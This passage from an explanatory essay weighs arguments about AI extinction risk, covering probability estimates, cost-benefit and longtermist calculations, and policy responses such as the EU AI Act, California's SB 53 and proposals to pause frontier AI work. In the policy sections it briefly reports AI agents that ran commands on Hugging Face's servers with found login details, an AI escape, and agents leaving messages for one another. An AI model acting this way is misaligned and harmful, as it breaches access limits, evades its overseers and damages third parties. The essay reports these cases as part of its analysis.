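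A related objection is that extinction requires many things to go wrong in turn. The Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book says their thesis depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* similarly separates the book's stated premises from its implicit ones. Suppose a reader gives a 40% chance that alignment fails, a 50% chance that the misaligned AI would then win, and a 50% chance that nothing beforehand, such as a frightening accident, leads people to stop. Multiplying these gives a 10% chance of disaster, even though none of the three guesses sounds very optimistic.

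People who fear extinction reply that multiplying many cautious estimates gives too low a result, a worry Carlsmith had about his own estimate. Suppose an argument has ten steps, each with a true probability of 95% if the earlier ones hold. The probability that all ten hold is about 60%, but someone who cautiously puts each step at 80% gets about 11%.

Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican nominee. Silver gave him about a 50% chance of surviving each, which made his overall chance about 2%. Trump won the nomination, which does not by itself prove that 2% was wrong, but the calculation was flawed. Surviving the first three stages would have shown that Trump was stronger than Silver thought, so his chance at the fourth should have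 been well above 50%. Similarly, if alignment failed because AI had become very capable very quickly, the AI would also be more likely to win.

The reply shows only that multiplying the probabilities can give too low an estimate. The steps still have to be defended, and the choice of steps can also make the estimate too high. If survival required ten separate things to go right, each with a 90% chance, the chance of survival would be only 35%. A list of what must go right therefore tends to produce a higher estimate of disaster than a list of what must go wrong. Anyone using this method should repeat the calculation with fewer steps, as Carlsmith did.

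### How earlier forecasts turned out

Some forecasts of AI progress can now be checked, unlike forecasts of catastrophe. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the early results of its tournament. One question was whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, by 2025. The superforecasters had put the chance at 2.3% and the AI experts at 8.6%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard. Across this and three other measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

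Individual sceptics have made similar mistakes. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander says Pinker has doubted since about 2019 that AI could become much more intelligent than it already was, and has repeated this as each new generation of GPT models proved him wrong. Alexander is not a neutral judge, since he helped write *AI 2027*. Pinker's underlying point, which is harder to refute than his forecasts, is that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

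People who predict doom have a poor record too. *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (Shariatmadari, 2025) recalls that Yudkowsky once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (Marcus) quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says such people have been wrong "nearly without exception". Mock's claim is too sweeping, because many of them correctly expected AI to improve quickly.

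These records give both sides only limited evidence about extinction. The superforecasters' mistake is a reason to expect powerful AI sooner than they did, and someone who relies on their 0.38% should probably raise it a little. But they may have given a low figure because they thought machines would be easy to control or people hard to kill, and a mathematics contest does not test either belief. The Institute found little connection between participants' accuracy on questions that had been resolved and their estimates of extinction risk.

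Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) notes that civilisation still exists despite past predictions that nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation or global warming would destroy it. The essay concedes that each prediction needs judging on its own reasoning, but suggests that modern societies are drawn to the idea of a technological apocalypse whether or not one is coming.

The failure of past predictions of catastrophe is a good reason to be suspicious of a new one, but it is weak evidence that the new one is false. If 20 predicted disasters had each had a 5% chance of ending civilisation, the chance of surviving all of them would still have been 36%. People can also count only the failed predictions, because nobody would be left to count a correct one. Some dangers receded partly because governments acted on the warnings, as when they banned the chemicals that were destroying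 the ozone layer.

### Where the two sides part

More discussion does not seem to bring the estimates together. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spend two months reading and discussing the risk. The worried group's median for an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Their medians for a wider range of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. Much of their disagreement was apparently about how soon such outcomes could happen.

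Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied a much larger set of arguments without bringing anyone together. They took 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, released between 2018 and 2026, and used language models to break down what each guest said about AI risk into a conclusion and its premises. They then used the models to compare optimists with pessimists and look for the *root* disagreements, those that would remain even if the two sides settled everything else. The table shows the results for existential risk, and its last column shows how common each kind of premise was in the arguments compared.

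| Kind of premise | Example | Share of root disagreements | Share of premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Defensive AI systems can make failures recoverable | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will emerge gradually | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present or past fact | New technologies have always led to countermeasures | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value | Extinction is unacceptable | 11.1% | 16.6% |

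Disagreements about definitions account for the remaining 4%. Guests talked a lot about facts but seldom disagreed about them. They disagreed mostly about what AI will become and what would follow, questions that evidence could in principle settle.

LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and good ideas to spread quickly through the industry, so that no one gains a lasting advantage. He thinks that if an AI tried to manipulate people, their own AI assistants would block it, as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual-motion machine, because the most complex software ever written would have to run for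 a century or more without a single bug.

The arguments about jobs were also mainly about forecasts and causes, but about a third of the disagreements over AI companions concerned values. For example, the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doubted that a relationship with a machine was as good as one with a person, though he did not dispute that chatbots can reduce loneliness.

The percentages are rough. Fridman mostly invites people who like to talk about technology, and guests chosen from trade unions or churches might have argued more about values. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but they did not check how the disagreements were classified. Some labels also look doubtful. For example, the models classed Yampolskiy's remark that existential risks allow no second chance as a statement of fact, although it is true by definition.

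The method may also miss an important difference in values. LeCun and Yampolskiy can agree that extinction is unacceptable and still disagree about how many years of medical progress people should give up to lower its probability from 2% to 1%. Guests who disagree about whether the danger is real seldom get to that question.

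## How much should a small chance of extinction count?

Suppose the chance that AI kills everyone is only one in a thousand, which is lower than the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. The *expected* number of deaths is that probability multiplied by the number of people who would die, about eight billion. The result is about eight million, slightly more than the official worldwide death toll of COVID-19. This figure counts only people alive today, so it doesn't depend on caring about future generations.

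Eight million is an average that no actual outcome would match, since AI either kills everyone or does not. Insurers can rely on averages because they cover thousands of houses, but humanity has only one future, so that justification doesn't carry over directly. Still, anyone who rejects expected values needs some other way to decide how much effort an unlikely disaster deserves.

The answer also depends on how much of the risk the effort would remove. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) uses a 2021 estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. At that price, saving eight million lives would cost $40 billion. A programme that removed the whole one-in-a-thousand risk for $40 billion would save lives as cheaply as bed nets, but one that removed a tenth of the risk would have to cost no more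 than $4 billion to match them.

### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Governments often spend far more than $5,000 to save a life. American agencies look at how much people will pay to slightly reduce their risk of death, or how much extra they must earn to accept a slightly higher one. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life.

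In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply this method to global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least five billion people. They start from Ord's estimates for the next century: 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a risk of about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant.

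In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley propose a package of American measures that includes prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, of which about $517 billion would benefit Americans who are already alive. On these estimates, the package's benefits exceed its cost even without counting foreigners or future generations.

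The 0.1 points are the weakest part of the calculation. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds like ours, and say the package would plausibly prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. The claim is modest, at about a twentieth of the risk they start from, but they have not measured the reduction. AI is also a small part of the package, at most $10 billion, and nearly all the rest pays for defences against pandemics. By the same arithmetic, the AI spending would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

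In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025), a Stanford economist, considers AI alone. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of American GDP per head. He then allows for the possibility that spending would not reduce the danger much. In his main case, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction in ten years' time, and even unlimited spending could remove only half of that risk. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The table shows how much he finds society should spend in each of those ten years, and how that amount changes when one assumption changes.

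| Assumption | Best spending, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% |
| Extinction risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Extinction risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Extinction risk of 0.1% | 0% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| Future people, as many as are alive now, also count | 29.5% |

Because most of these assumptions are guesses, Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations. He told Gilson (2026) that the right amount was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". His modelling suggests spending at least 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

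Jones concludes that if the risk is one in a thousand, we should spend nothing to reduce it. He reaches this conclusion because he assumes that money does little to protect lives, not because he values them less in that case. Shulman and Thornley assume that a little over 1% of a year's GDP removes 0.1 percentage points of risk, which makes each dollar about 30 times as effective as in Jones's main case. Nobody has measured how much a dollar of AI safety research lowers the chance of extinction, but if Shulman and Thornley are closer to the truth, even a one-in-a-thousand risk could justify a large programme.

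### Counting the people who would never be born

Longtermists think these sums leave out most of what is at stake. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone. He thought the second would be many times worse, because it would also prevent all the lives that the survivors' descendants could have lived. The loss of that future is one of Ord's main reasons for putting existential risk first.

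Greaves and MacAskill (2019) argue in *The case for strong longtermism* that in a wide class of decisions, the best option is the one with the best effects on the very long-run future. They also defend a separate claim about what people *ought* to do, as Thornley explains in a *Summary* of the paper. Someone could accept that an outcome is best without thinking everyone has a duty to bring it about.

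In 2013 Bostrom imagined Earth supporting a billion people at a time for another billion years. If each lived for a century, there would be 10 million billion future lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. On the same assumptions, a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction would mean an expected loss of ten trillion future lives, over a million times the expected loss of eight million lives among people alive today.

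Shulman and Thornley object that this argument "overshoots". If losing future generations is an overwhelming loss, governments should demand extreme sacrifices from people today for tiny reductions in risk. They might have to cut pensions and medical care to fund sealed underground colonies whose residents would train to rebuild civilisation. Voters would never accept this, so Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to campaign for ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which they think would reduce existential risk by almost as much. Their objection is about what a democracy can do and leaves open whether longtermism is true.

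### If the danger never passes

Thorstad questions Bostrom's arithmetic, which treats preventing extinction now as if it secured the next billion years, even though something else could kill humanity in a later century. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need to keep the risk of extinction below about two in a million in every century.

Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, shows the effect with a simple model from Ord, in which every century has the same value and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected number of further centuries is then (1 − r)/r. The last column of the table shows the gain, in years of human existence, from lowering the risk in this century alone by 0.1 percentage points.

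| Risk per century | Chance of surviving ten centuries | Expected further centuries | Gain from lowering this century's risk by 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 4 | 6 months |
| 1% | 90% | 99 | 10 years |
| 0.1% | 99% | 999 | 100 years |

In this model, people who think humanity is in great danger have the weakest reason to reduce that danger. If the risk of extinction is 20% per century, humanity's future is short even if it survives this century, so there is less to save. Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth only one extra century, whatever the level of risk.

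If humanity can expect about 500 more years once this century's danger is gone, and people now alive have about 40 years left on average, then survival is roughly 12 times more valuable than if only people now alive counted. That is still a large increase, but it is far smaller than a millionfold one, and survival would not automatically outweigh every other concern.

Longtermists can reply with the *time of perils* hypothesis, which holds that humanity is passing through a short dangerous period and will be much safer afterward. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century after that. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 16 centuries. (Thorstad writes 160, but his table and formula give that figure for a later risk of 0.01%.) If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries instead, the same reduction is worth only a tenth of a century. Thorstad compares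 this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. It makes sense for the person to do everything possible to survive if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

Thorstad sees little reason to expect such a fall. Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser and more united, but Thorstad thinks this argument has too little detail. India and China each contain more than 15% of the world's people, so a world government would have fewer than seven times as many people to protect as either country's government has now. Thorstad sets aside the suggestion most relevant here, that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by managing the other risks. If it could, this century would matter far more than his simple model implies.

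Thorstad's argument also requires more than doubt about the time of perils. If there is even a 10% chance that the risk will drop to 0.01% per century after this one, surviving this century is worth about 1,000 centuries in expectation. A longtermist can accept that Thorstad is probably right and still prioritize preventing extinction, though nearly all the expected value then comes from a future they consider unlikely.

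### Pascal's mugging

Relying on unlikely but vast futures leads to a problem called *Pascal's mugging*. Yudkowsky named it in 2007, and Bostrom later told it as a story. An unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a reward. Pascal doesn't believe him, but the mugger can name a reward so large that the expected gain exceeds the contents of the wallet, however improbable Pascal finds the promise. If Pascal always follows expected value, he has to hand over his wallet to anyone who promises enough.

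One response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a man of 56 would die on a given day. Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but estimates of a few per cent, or even one in a thousand, are far above Buffon's. On Shulman and Thornley's figures, an American has about a 1 in 800 chance of dying on the roads over a decade, and nobody thinks that risk is too small to justify seat belts. The case based on present lives also doesn't involve limitless stakes, since it counts about eight billion people who already exist.

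The worry is more serious when it concerns how much one action changes the risk. Suppose a donation lowers a 3% risk by one in a billion. Counting only people now alive, it saves eight lives in expectation, which would be worth $40,000 at the price of saving a life with bed nets. With Bostrom's future population, it saves ten million lives and would be worth $50 billion. Nobody can tell whether a particular donation lowers the risk by one in a billion or one in a trillion, or even raises it. So a person can take a 3% risk of extinction very seriously without accepting that a barely detectable effect on it outweighs millions of present lives.

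### What would be bad about extinction?

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, separates the process of *going* extinct from the state of *being* extinct, much as people distinguish dying from being dead. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be bad if it caused suffering or cut lives short. Torres describes three kinds of view about the rest:

- **Equivalence views.** Extinction is only as bad as the suffering and early deaths involved in it.
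- **Further-loss views.** Extinction is also bad because of what would be missing afterwards, such as future happiness, art or science.
- **Pro-extinctionist views.** Dying out could be terrible, but a world without people would be better than one with them.

In one of Torres's examples, a superintelligence persuades everyone to stop having children, using good arguments and no coercion, and humanity dies out over 120 years. On an equivalence view, nothing bad has necessarily happened. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, would have disagreed, since he thought a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Most pro-extinctionists would welcome humanity's extinction in this case.

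Almost all pro-extinctionists would be horrified if an AI killed everyone. David Benatar, a leading pro-extinctionist, accepts extinction only if people bring it about by choosing not to have children. Torres broadly holds an equivalence view, which says that extinction is bad only if the way it happens is bad, and still sees very strong reasons to prevent an AI from killing everyone. People who knew that humanity was ending might also suffer more than the victims of other disasters, because they could not take comfort in anyone surviving them.

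Someone with a further-loss view need not be a longtermist. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler mentions singing, friendship, family celebrations and jokes among the things that would vanish with humanity. A person could deeply regret losing these things without multiplying the loss by the number of people who might have enjoyed them.

Pro-extinctionists often point to how much people suffer now. Torres, who has some sympathy with them, lists figures such as 735 million malnourished people and 50 million in modern slavery. But these figures leave out everything that makes people, including many who suffer, want to go on living. People can also reduce hunger and slavery, and extinction would end their chance to do so.

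The question is more complicated if machines outlive humanity. Greaves and MacAskill define humanity broadly, as Bostrom and Ord do, and include non-biological descendants with at least comparable moral status. Torres points out that, by this definition, an AI could kill every member of our species without causing "human extinction" if the AI had such status and counted as a descendant. Thorstad notes that some people might not call a future without humanity a catastrophe, because humanity's successors could be wiser and more numerous.

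This would matter only if the successors had lives worth caring about. A machine with no experiences that filled the galaxy with paperclips would replace nothing that Scheffler values. Even admirable successors would not excuse killing eight billion people, just as raising a happy family in a victim's house would not excuse the murder. The idea of worthy heirs is more persuasive when people freely choose to have fewer children and share the world with machines they have good reason to respect.

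### The claims of people harmed now

People who want to put present harms first can argue that those harms, and the benefits of fixing them, are more certain. Hospital software that underestimates how ill Black patients are is hurting someone this year, and researchers can correct it and check the result. They cannot check in the same way whether a safety project made extinction less likely. A calculation of expected deaths already allows for uncertainty, so uncertainty alone is not a reason to do nothing. But estimates of what safety spending achieves are so rough that it could be an excellent bargain or a waste.

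Present problems may also be easier to reduce. If bed nets stayed as cheap as GiveWell estimated, $10 billion would save two million lives. To do as much for people now alive, $10 billion of AI safety work would have to lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 4,000. Shulman and Thornley's test requires a reduction of only 1 in 65,000, because it values each American life at $7 million. A programme can therefore pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and still do less good than other uses of the money. In practice, the cheapest ways to save lives would run out before anyone had spent $10 billion. Many harms from AI are also much more expensive to prevent than malaria, so the comparison does not favour every kind of work on present problems.

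Fairness is a different kind of reason. A driver who injures a cyclist owes her compensation, even if the same money would save more lives elsewhere. Similarly, a company whose software wrongly denies people jobs or medical care owes them a remedy, and funding research on extinction does not fulfill that duty. Thorstad lists such duties of repair among the possible objections to longtermism. They apply to whoever did the wrong, but they do not settle how a government should divide a research budget. The people AI harms today would also die if humanity went extinct, so they too have a stake in preventing it.

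### Which conclusions need longtermism?

| Conclusion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| It would be terrible if AI killed everyone | Almost any moral view |
| A 1% risk within ten years justifies spending much more than today | Concern for people now alive, and spending that reduces the risk |
| A 0.1% risk justifies a large programme | The same, and unusually cheap ways to reduce the risk |
| Peaceful, voluntary extinction would be bad | A further-loss view |
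| Tiny reductions in risk outweigh almost any present harm | Longtermism, some chance of a long and safe future, and a willingness to act on tiny probabilities |

The choice of view matters most for how long people should wait for superintelligence. If only people now alive count, as in the earlier calculation of the harm from delay, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point justifies waiting about 17 months. Bostrom, reasoning as a utilitarian who counts future lives, calculated in 2003 that the same reduction would justify waiting more than ten million years.

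These calculations all count deaths, so they do not easily account for disempowerment, which people might survive. People do not have to be longtermists to object to losing all say over how they live. But agencies that can put a price on a one-in-10,000 chance of death have no standard figure for the loss of self-government, so a cost-benefit analysis could easily leave it out.

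## What changes if governments treat the threat as existential?

Courts can compensate victims of discriminatory hiring software, but they could do nothing after an AI system had taken permanent control of humanity. A government that takes this possibility seriously therefore has a reason to intervene before anyone builds or releases such a system, even if the evidence is much weaker than it would normally want.

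People who worry most about extinction or disempowerment want measures aimed at the most advanced models. They ask for tests by outsiders, a public authority that can block a model, slower development or a pause, and eventually an international agreement. People who worry most about societal harm want rules on how employers, hospitals and police forces use AI, clear liability when it hurts someone, and protection for workers, personal data and elections.

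Many of them also want governments to limit the power of large companies. In *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, Ali compares cloud computing with the American railways. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control about two-thirds of the cloud market, and the railways once controlled 90% of coal transport. Governments responded by regulating the railways' prices. Ali thinks they could also ban cloud companies from favouring some customers over others, and split the companies up if necessary. This competition policy makes sense whether or not anyone builds a superintelligence.

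### What official texts call the danger

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers both kinds of danger, in separate parts. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, education and credit. Other rules cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

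"Systemic risk" in the act means harm to health, safety, rights or society that can spread widely. The examples in its preamble include models that copy themselves, harmful bias, and a chain reaction that could affect "up to an entire city". The definition would cover an AI takeover as well as many less severe events.

The act's duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but an amendment in July 2026 postponed its high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. It therefore already regulates the most powerful models but not yet most hiring software. Narayanan and Kapoor, who worry more about the hiring software, doubt that "high-risk" is a useful category. They point out in *AI as Normal Technology* that tasks within hiring or insurance range from automated decisions about people to reading scanned text. The act partly allows for this by exempting some software that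 performs only a narrow procedural task.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by Bengio, uses "systemic" in almost the opposite sense. Its systemic risks include disruption to jobs and the erosion of people's autonomy, while it classes loss of control over AI as a malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability. The *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers* (2026), a briefing from the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute, applies the word to risks that emerge when AI's capabilities interact with institutions and infrastructure. A minister who warns of systemic risk could therefore mean loss of control over AI, mass unemployment or a failing power grid.

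In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its priorities became weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The new remit excluded some societal harms but included others, such as fraud, so it was not limited to the risk of extinction.

American states have passed separate laws for the two concerns. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers (the companies building the most advanced models), defines a "catastrophic risk" as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve something such as help with a biological weapon or a model that evades its developer's control. Lawfare notes that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act spare smaller companies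 by applying only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, although start-ups dispute that this frees them from the burden. Since January 2026, an Illinois employment law has forbidden employers to use AI in ways that discriminate and required them to tell workers when they use it.

Governments can apply these legal categories without believing that AI could cause human extinction. Anthropic does use the word "existential" in a regulatory filing quoted in a Korea Times editorial, but a company's warning about its own products doesn't oblige anyone to make them safer.

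Low thresholds are practical because politicians who think superintelligence is a fantasy can still vote to prevent an incident that kills 51 people. But rules designed for such incidents may be too slow for a takeover. Under SB 53, a developer generally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. OpenAI's agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers the day after they found login details for the company.

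### Proposals to slow down

Anthropic had supported transparency laws like these, but in June 2026 its head, Amodei, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that they were no longer enough. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he wanted compulsory outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the others. A government agency could block or withdraw a model, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. Under Anthropic's policy framework, also called *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a federal law would override state laws only on the safety functions it covered, and states could still regulate matters such as child safety.

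By September he wanted companies to slow down as well. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing his mind, the growing use of AI to build its successors and the attack on Hugging Face. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps:

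- Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, so that they can check how it trains its models and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

By the earlier calculation of the losses from waiting, a two-year delay would be worth having if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 1.4 percentage points. Amodei gave reasons to expect a large reduction, but nobody has measured how much a year of research improves safety.

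Altman agreed with Amodei and promised OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk also backed him, but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding releases would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which came from agents being tested inside OpenAI. Evaluators working there might have noticed the message boards.

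Both leading companies had already interrupted some of their work. OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped part of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. After the escape of 20 September, it paused other training of its most capable models, along with tests and uses that involved software tools. Anthropic suspended outside hacking tests and some riskier training for several weeks. Each company decided for itself when to stop and restart, and no rival was required to pause too.

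*Coordinated Pausing* proposes that if a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer should pause the relevant work and tell the other developers, who would also pause until everyone had met certain safety thresholds. In the weakest version, developers pause voluntarily under public pressure. In stronger versions, they agree in advance to pause, or they share a single auditor. These versions may conflict with competition law, because rivals who jointly hold back a product can look like a cartel. In the strongest version, the law requires developers to test and pause, and this is the only version that would bind a company that refused to take part.

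President Trump rejected a slowdown. Alberto Romero writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump answered Amodei by saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve American dominance and shut China out of AI governance. It had some reason to be suspicious, because Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips from China so that China would not overtake the United States during a slowdown. From Amodei's perspective, a country that slowed down without a secure lead would be trusting its rival to do the same. Some strategists instead expect the great powers to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close to dominance.

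Trump has supported narrower measures. In a June executive order focused on cybersecurity, he asked companies to give the government access to advanced models a month before release. An earlier draft had specified 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* reports that each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the head of Microsoft and the founder of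 Amazon attended without signing.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets no common auditor or testing method, so a company could choose a lenient auditor and an easy test. None of the four layers limits how capable a model may become or how fast. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Critics can still build on the accord, because its signatories accepted that these steps might eventually become law.

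In November, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for such a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argued that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully people build and govern AI, and rejected the comparison to rolling dice with fixed odds. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei presented the principles as a minimum and opposed a broad federal override of state laws. Mowshowitz responds that Anthropic encourages rivals both to copy its safety practices and to race. He considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, so he doesn't think the first effect makes up for the second.

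### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should focus on *resilience*, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They reject the cost-benefit analysis that Jones and others apply to extinction, because the probabilities are guesses that can differ by orders of magnitude. They prefer policies that would help, or at least do no damage, even if the beliefs behind them proved wrong.

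They also object that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, such as the belief that a superintelligence might kill everyone. This principle can also count against developers, because a company that builds a system its own staff think might kill everyone imposes a risk on millions of people who reasonably reject its assurances.

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly criticize *nonproliferation*, which means limiting how many people can obtain powerful AI. Governments might do this by licensing developers, controlling exports of chips, or banning *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, run and alter. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such limits would be hard to enforce, because the methods are widely known and the cost of training keeps falling. If only a few models remained, one flaw could affect everything that relied on them,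 as computer worms once spread through the many machines running Microsoft Windows.

Kapoor and Narayanan extended the argument in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They consider a measure more extraordinary the more it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Voluntary tests before release rank low on this scale, while requiring a licence for every new model would rank much higher. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that voluntary tests could give defenders time to prepare.

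The essay draws its historical lesson from encryption software. In the 1990s the American government restricted its export because criminals could use it, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. The government later gave up most of these controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Nuclear nonproliferation worked better because bombs need enriched uranium, though it came at enormous cost. Kapoor and Narayanan say AI has no such physical bottleneck. That is true of models people can already download, but less true of the next frontier model, because building it takes huge numbers of advanced chips that few firms can make.

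In cybersecurity, resilience means paying people to report flaws, repairing software faster, and giving hospitals, schools and power companies the same AI tools that attackers have. Against biological attacks, it means screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would hinder an attacker whether or not he had used a chatbot. Writing at RAND, Jackson (2026) makes a related case in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* for treating resilience as a core part of competing in AI.

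Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have neglected to build stronger defences. Doing so requires money from legislators and cooperation among many agencies, while a president can restrict a few companies on his own authority. They think open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions can at most give governments time to build those defences.

The argument for resilience is persuasive about misuse by people, but less so about AI takeover, because resilience assumes that people will still be able to recover. Screening DNA orders would obstruct an AI trying to make a pathogen, just as it obstructs a terrorist, but nobody knows whether defences built to stop human attackers would stop a much more capable AI.

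### Careless and malicious people

If AI becomes dangerous only when people are reckless, ignorant or malicious, perhaps ordinary safeguards against such people are enough. Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty. According to the argument, human failings are necessary for AI to pose an existential risk, so reducing them would reduce the risk. Society has good reasons to do this anyway, since these failings also cause accidents and abuse. There is therefore little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over.

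They agree that many serious risks would shrink if people were more careful, but they reject the conclusion. Society can work on both problems, and people may need to study takeover scenarios to learn which mistakes matter most. For example, a company might train its staff to protect passwords but not think to check whether its AI agents were leaving messages for one another.

They also doubt that human failings are always necessary. Several teams might each act sensibly and publish results that are dangerous only in combination. If a defender counts the teams' failure to coordinate as another human failing, then every technological disaster comes from human failings, and the claim no longer helps anyone decide what to do. For example, investigators traced two 1954 crashes of the Comet, an early jet airliner, to metal fatigue, which better-behaved pilots could not have prevented. The engineers'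 incomplete knowledge was a human limitation, but overcoming it required studying the metal.

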